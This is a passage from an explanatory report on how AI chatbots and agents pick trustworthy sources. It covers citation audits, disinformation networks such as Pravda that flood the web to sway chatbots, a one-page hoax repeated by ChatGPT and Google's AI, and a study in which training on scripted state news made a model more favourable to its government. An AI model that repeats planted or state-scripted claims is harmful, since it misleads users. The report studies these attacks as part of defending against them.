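|---|---|---|
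| GPT-5 | 8.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 30.1% | 12.3% |
| All ten models | 27.1% | 30.6% |

Across all the citations, the two failures were roughly independent, so about half had at least one. Xu and colleagues likewise found little connection between the quality of a source and how faithfully an overview reported it. A developer who gives GPT-5 a list of excellent sites would still have to check whether it reports them correctly.

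### When the right page is missing

An assistant can also fail because it never finds the page it needs. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a two-week test of six chatbots in February 2026. Researchers wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details in each day's stories from six regional BBC services in different languages. The best chatbots answered about 95% correctly, and the six together got 12% wrong (1,497 of 12,600 answers).

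In 39% of the errors, the chatbot hadn't found anything relevant enough. In another 33%, it had found a different source on the same topic and answered from that. For example, a BBC Hindi story reported that 7% of the world's merchant sailors were Indian, but a chatbot answered 10%, based on an English-language industry site that put the figure at 10–12%. When the chatbots found the right source, they nearly always gave the right answer.

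The BBC bars many AI crawlers. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5 did so in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. Some of the difference in accuracy may therefore reflect which companies respect the ban. The multiple-choice format also made the test easier, and accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points when the chatbots had to write their own answers.

The researchers then made one detail false in some of the questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell to 19%, while Grok 4's fell only to 70%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, so flagging an error didn't always lead to a correct answer. These errors were subtler than the propaganda in NPR's audit, and nobody had published a fact check about them.

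### Pravda, hot dogs and information gaps

Some publishers try to influence AI answers. NewsGuard found that a Moscow-based network called Pravda was spreading false claims across the web to influence chatbots rather than to persuade readers directly, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes state-backed outlets that imitate real news sites and optimise their pages for search engines.

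Researchers disagree about why this sometimes works. One explanation is that assistants believe the network's many professional-looking pages over better sources. The other is that the network fills information gaps, topics on which hardly anyone reliable has published. If the first is right, developers should concentrate on blocking the network. If the second is right, blocking it would remove the false answer, but someone would still have to publish a true one.

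Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found evidence for the second explanation. According to NPR, his working paper shows that AI tools are inaccurate more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. But Vykopal and colleagues' results show that assistants also cite disinformation sites when reliable sources exist. On the war in Ukraine, the assistants cited such sites about 130 times, even though all of the claims had already been fact-checked. Roughly 75% of these citations were to sites tied to Russian propaganda, such as News Pravda. An assistant may cite a propaganda site to show where a false claim came from, however, so a citation doesn't prove that the assistant presented the claim as true.

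The two explanations also overlap, because flooding works best where there is a gap. Suppose a network publishes ten pages on a topic and an assistant reads three pages at random. If there are only two reliable pages, the chance that it reads neither is

$$\frac{10}{12} \times \frac{9}{11} \times \frac{8}{10} \approx 55\%$$

With 20 reliable pages, the chance of missing all of them falls to 3%. (Real search tools don't choose pages at random, but the number of reliable pages should matter in a similar way.)

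The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact came close to testing this directly. From February 2026, it asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about false claims just before publishing its articles on them, and asked again afterwards. It found 39 major errors in the first five months, though it didn't report an overall error rate. After it published an article about a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window, every model that had called the picture real corrected itself. But two Gemini models still described a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real after Full Fact published its article on it.

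OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had given links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its public website "consistently debunked" the same claims. These are reasonable objections to judging the consumer products by these errors. However, Google ran its check after Full Fact contacted it, when fact checks were already available, so the check doesn't show how Gemini would have answered earlier.

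The clearest example of a gap in coverage is a hoax by a BBC journalist, who claimed in a blog post to be a champion hot-dog eater. Gadget Review's *Google’s AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles* reports that Google's AI search features were repeating the claim within 24 hours, and Landymore reports that ChatGPT repeated it too. One page was enough because nobody else had written about the journalist's hot-dog eating. The same trick would probably fail for a well-covered subject, such as who won the last World Cup.

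A list of known propaganda sites wouldn't have stopped the hoax, but an assistant could have told the user that its only source was the person who benefited from the claim. A search about an obscure heater poses a similar problem, because a single false recall story may be the only page that names the model.

### Why the rates differ so much

The measured rate depends heavily on which questions an audit asks. NewsGuard's 48.2% applies to election questions involving particular partisan sites. As a made-up example, if only 1 in 100 election questions involved such sites, and chatbots never cited them otherwise, the rate for all election questions would be about 0.5%. Xu and colleagues used searches much closer to normal use, although half were about sport. They tested whether the cited pages supported the claims in the answers, not whether those claims were true. None of these audits combines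 a representative sample of people's questions with a check of whether the answers were right.

An audit's results also depend on whether it counts citations or answers, since an assistant can look worse per answer simply because it cites more pages. In Seo and colleagues' study, 13.1% of Claude Sonnet's citations failed to support the sentence they were attached to, and its answers averaged 12.7 citations each. At least one citation failed in 63% of answers. The figure would have been 83% if citations had failed independently, so the failures were probably clustered in certain answers.

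The ranking of assistants also depends on which mistake is counted. Perplexity had the lowest share of low-credibility citations in Vykopal and colleagues' study, but in Podqi's study it showed risky shops more often than ChatGPT or Gemini did. A developer choosing a shopping assistant therefore can't rely on an audit of political claims.

### Changes since 2025

NewsGuard (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their responses to questions about controversial news in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Part of the increase came from the chatbots no longer refusing to answer, as they had for 31% of the questions in 2024. Among the questions they did answer, the share of responses with false claims rose from about 26% to 35%.

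The chatbots in NPR's 2026 audit failed about a quarter of the time, even though NPR also counted muddled answers as failures. This suggests some improvement, but the questions and the set of chatbots were different.

AI assistants may also have become better at finding news stories. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify each article. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools generally gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined, and invented some links. By February 2026, the best chatbots in the Stanford test could correctly answer more than nine in ten questions about that day's news, but the questions were multiple choice, which is easier than identifying an article from an excerpt.

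## Who should choose the authorities?

Several of these audits needed existing ratings from NewsGuard or Media Bias/Fact Check to count bad sources. An agent's developer faces the same problem under all five views, because someone has to write the allow-list, pick the seeds, admit signers to the trust list, settle the old cases that test a track record, or select the training data. That could be the developer, the user, an independent rater or the state.

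### The developer's list

Developers already choose most of the authorities, and there are good reasons to leave the choice to them. They can see where an agent goes wrong across many conversations, and they can enforce a list in code. If the agent sends a shopper to a fake shop, one company is responsible.

Outsiders can rarely see what the developer chose. In response to NPR's test of foreign propaganda, OpenAI pointed to its rule that assistants should focus on "evidence-based information from reliable sources", which doesn't specify the sources. The French company Mistral told NewsGuard that its assistant, Vibe, relies on vetted websites and that it blacklists untrustworthy ones. But in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, NewsGuard's Lin and Blachez (2026) describe asking Vibe whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president.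 Vibe said in English that there was no credible evidence of this, but in Mandarin it said yes and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Nobody outside Mistral can tell whether Xinhua had passed the vetting or the blacklist had failed.

Developers can reasonably keep a ranking formula secret to make an agent harder to manipulate, since a spammer who knows the formula can write pages to suit it. This is a weak reason to hide a list of trusted sources, because knowing that Reuters is on the list doesn't help a spammer join it.

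### Convergence and the user's choice

The best-developed case for letting users choose comes from the dispute over certificate authorities. In *SSL And The Future Of Authenticity*, written a few months before the DigiNotar break-in, the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike (2011) argued that the system lacked "trust agility". He meant that people should be able to revise a decision to trust someone at any time, and that each user should be able to decide where to anchor their own trust. Many people thought the problem was the number of organisations that could sign certificates, about 650 at the time, but Marlinspike disagreed because nobody had been any happier when there was only one.

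Marlinspike accepted that users have to trust some authority, but he objected that they could never change which ones they trusted. If he deleted a large certificate authority (CA) from his browser, a large share of secure websites would stop working for him, and browser makers had the same problem. A CA has little reason to stay trustworthy if users and browser makers can't drop it.

That August he presented Convergence, an add-on for Firefox that replaced CAs with notaries, servers that anyone can run. In *Convergence*, Willis (2011) explains how it worked. Suppose a shopper in a café opens the heater regulator's site. The browser receives a certificate and asks several notaries elsewhere which certificate they get from the site. If they all get the same one as the browser, it is probably genuine, because someone who controls the café's Wi-Fi is unlikely to control the notaries' connections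 too. To protect the shopper's privacy, the browser sends its requests through another notary, which can identify the shopper but can't read the requests. This hides the shopper's identity from the notaries that answer.

Users chose their notaries and how many of them had to agree. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of fooling any one notary, independently of the others. With three notaries, the chance of fooling at least two is

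$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

and the chance of fooling all three is 1 in 8,000. Requiring all three to agree is therefore safer, but one broken notary can then block a genuine site.

The agility came from the overlap between notaries. Deleting a CA cuts a user off from every site that depends on it, but a user who deletes a notary can still check the same sites through the others. Websites also didn't have to change anything.

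Browser makers still rejected Convergence. Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome, gave Google's reasons in ImperialViolet's *Why not Convergence?* (2011). He wrote that "99.99% of Chrome users would never change the default settings", and said he was not exaggerating. Nearly everyone would therefore use the notaries that came with Chrome, and Chrome would stop working if those notaries did. Google would have to run them itself, so Chrome would be sending Google queries about the sites people visited. The three notaries in the calculation above would then no longer be independent, and the attacker's chance could rise back towards 5%.

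Notaries also had practical problems. A café's login page often blocks all other traffic until the customer signs in, so the browser can't reach a notary to check the page. Notaries also can't reach a company's internal servers. In the mailing-list thread *Convergence* (2014), Mozilla's Daniel Veditz asked who would pay the notaries and why. He argued that they would add little if they only repeated a CA's verdict, and would become a kind of CA if they used their own judgement.

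Certificate Transparency and phased cut-off dates have since let browser makers drop even very large CAs, which Marlinspike had thought unrealistic. This achieves half of trust agility, because decisions about which CAs to trust can now be revised, but browser makers revise them and hardly any users do.

A version for agents could let each user pick a few raters and decide what happens when the raters disagree. The login pages wouldn't matter much, and a short delay would be tolerable. Choosing would also be easier than in 2011, since a user could tell the agent to trust a particular consumer magazine. But most people would probably keep the default, so the developer would still be choosing for them.

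Some users who choose their own authorities would pick ones that tell them what they want to hear. A developer can limit the damage without taking the choice away. The agent could check the regulator's list for recalls whatever the user's settings, but let the user choose the raters for political news. It could also mention when its default raters disagree with the user's.

### Independent raters and their critics

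Few users or developers have time to examine thousands of news sites, so both may prefer to hire a specialist. An independent rater can serve many developers at once, and it doesn't profit from any one agent's answers. Critics object that a small company with its own political leanings can influence what millions of people read. This dispute has reached the courts in the United States.

In November 2024, Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and now its chairman, wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that he also said NewsGuard seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass". In May 2025, the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records for an investigation into whether advertisers and ad agencies had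 colluded to withhold ads from certain publishers.

NewsGuard handed over 41,183 pages and then sued in February 2026. In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) argues that the government has no business trying to "un-bias" private expression. The FTC denies that it was retaliating. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson points out that 17 such demands were outstanding, many to organisations that don't rate news, and describes his earlier statements as ordinary remarks about enforcement priorities.

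Neither side's argument shows whether the ratings are biased. In one statement, Ferguson cites a congressional staff report that accused NewsGuard and others of steering advertising with "an unavoidable partisan lens", but a report from one side of a political dispute is weak evidence by itself. NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it. That is also weak evidence, since a rater can annoy both sides and still be harder on one.

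Agreement among raters is limited evidence that their scores are fair. The Complexity Science Hub study found that NewsGuard's ratings were consistent with those of other raters. This makes careless or eccentric scoring unlikely, but raters who shared a political outlook would also agree. The study also found that the sites NewsGuard leaves out don't lean to either side, but that finding concerns which sites get a score, not whether the scores are fair.

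A lower average score for right-leaning sites wouldn't prove bias either, because those sites may make more mistakes. A better test would compare how accurate left- and right-leaning sites with the same score are on stories with clear outcomes. If right-leaning sites with a score of 60 were accurate more often than left-leaning ones, NewsGuard would have been marking them down unfairly. Neither side appears to have published a test like this.

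NewsGuard also has a commercial conflict of interest. It sells companies access to its ratings and to a database of false claims. It also tests AI companies' chatbots on claims from that database and publishes the failures, which are good advertising for the database. The database is proprietary, so outsiders can't check whether the chosen claims are typical. NewsGuard does describe its methods and ask the companies for comment. When NPR graded chatbots' answers about claims that NewsGuard had supplied, the chatbots did fairly well. An audit would be even more convincing if someone with no commercial interest picked the claims.

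### The state as chooser

An elected government answers to voters, and courts can overrule it. It also has powers that no rater has, and a regulator may be able to order a manufacturer to recall a heater. Government agencies can also establish facts that a shopper or a newspaper would struggle to establish. In the Taiwan petition case, Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews. Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign interference, had found that AmigoNews was one of 13 fake news sites operated by employees of Chinese state media.

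But a government also has an interest in what people believe about it, and it can influence raters without rating sites itself. In April 2026, the FTC and eight states sued three advertising agencies and settled with them. According to the FTC's complaint, the agencies had agreed on common standards under which sites with "misinformation" risked losing advertising. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) bars one of the agencies, WPP, from choosing where to place advertisements based on "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or on journalistic standards set by a third party. A client can still ask for a list based on either. WPP neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

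The FTC then withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records. NewsGuard argues that the settlement makes matters worse by keeping it from selling its ratings to agencies. A judge refused to block the FTC's actions for now because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. At a later hearing, appeal judges pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on what harm it had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

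Supporters of the settlement can say that it leaves the choice with each client, much as Marlinspike wanted to leave it with each user, and stops a few agencies from deciding for everyone. Critics reply that the government now decides which reasons an agency may act on. MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions* (2025) reports that after an earlier, similar order, the advocacy group Public Knowledge said the FTC was policing "lawful expressive conduct". Courts can limit this kind of pressure. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, one blocked the FTC's demand to Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, before the FTC withdrew that demand too. The settlements cover advertising, so AI developers remain free to use NewsGuard's ratings.

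### When a state controls the sources

A government that controls its country's media can decide what there is for an agent to read, so it doesn't need to choose the agent's authorities. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced how this control affects models through their training data.

Researchers searched a public collection of Chinese web text used for training for long runs of words copied from news articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the collection, which is 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who removed those sites from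 the training data would miss most of the copies.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13B on different kinds of Chinese documents. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the model trained on ordinary web text answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news described China as a democracy.

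Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. The researchers then studied 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language tended to favour its government compared with their answers in English.

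The comparison across countries is only a correlation, and people who write in a country's language may like its government more. The Llama experiment is the best answer to this objection, because scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese text, but nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. The commercial models were also old, but Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the main tests on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and answers that favour the government, across 38 countries. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers were strongly favourable to China in both English and Chinese.

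These tests measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they were true. NewsGuard's July 2026 audit did check for false claims. Lin and Blachez asked 11 chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each of ten false claims that favoured China, in both English and Mandarin.

| | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Answers repeating the false claim, all chatbots | 24% | 33% |
| Claims about Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
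| Claims about the West | 15% | 25% |
| Meta AI | 10% | 25% |
| DeepSeek | 30% | 50% |
| Answers containing common propaganda phrases | 7% | 18% |

Eight of the 11 chatbots did worse in Mandarin, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. Each chatbot gave only 20 answers per language, so Meta AI's increase from 10% to 25% is a difference of three answers. The overall gap is more reliable, but it still depends on ten claims. NewsGuard also writes, citing the *Nature* study, that almost a quarter of the training text about Chinese leaders and institutions overlapped with state media, but that was the figure for the highest-scoring search term, and others were far lower.

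*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, August 2026) reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims favouring China 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer questions on topics Beijing considers sensitive. They therefore repeated falsehoods less than 53% of the time, though a user who gets no answer still doesn't learn that the claim is false.

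An agent can partly protect itself by searching in more than one language. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR about a conspiracy theory that had been debunked only in Turkish. A chatbot found the article and summarised it for him. This works only if someone was free to publish the correction.

### Facts or values?

Who chooses the authorities matters more when raters disagree mostly about values than when they disagree mostly about facts. Anyone can test how well raters judge facts, and the developer should use whichever rater does best. No test can settle a disagreement about values, so users then have a much stronger claim to choose for themselves.

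The Mandarin audit contains both kinds of disagreement. Whether millions of Taiwanese signed the petition is a question of fact. "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China" is largely a claim about who ought to govern Taiwan, which counting signatures can't settle. NewsGuard sensibly reported false claims and propaganda phrases separately.

The WPP order, by contrast, lists judgements about the veracity of news among "political or ideological viewpoints". The worry behind this is reasonable, since people do call claims misinformation because they dislike them. But if accuracy were only a matter of viewpoint, nobody could show that NewsGuard was unfair to conservative outlets or too lenient with left-leaning ones, because that requires comparing the outlets' accuracy independently of their politics.

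Raters can agree on all the facts and still rank sources differently. Suppose 100 of 1,000 heaters are under recall. The newspaper from the earlier example misses half of the recalls and falsely reports one for 1 in 100 of the other heaters. A safety blog misses only a tenth of the recalls but falsely reports one for 1 in 10 of the other heaters.

| | Missed recalls | Invented recalls |
|---|---|---|
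| Newspaper | 50 | 9 |
| Safety blog | 10 | 90 |

The blog misses 40 fewer recalls and invents 81 more, so it is the better source only if missing a recall is more than about twice as bad as inventing one. Most people would say it is when the product is a heater that might catch fire. If the stories were about politicians taking bribes, people would disagree about which mistake was worse, and fact-checking would not settle the disagreement.

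A single score hides a judgment about how much each kind of mistake matters. NewsGuard's 22 points for not publishing falsehoods and 12.5 for correcting errors are public, but no experiment could show that those are the right weights. If a rater published both error rates for each source, outsiders could check the numbers, and developers and users could make that judgment themselves. For example, a developer could set the agent to treat a missed recall as ten times worse than a false alarm, show this in the settings, and let the shopper change it.
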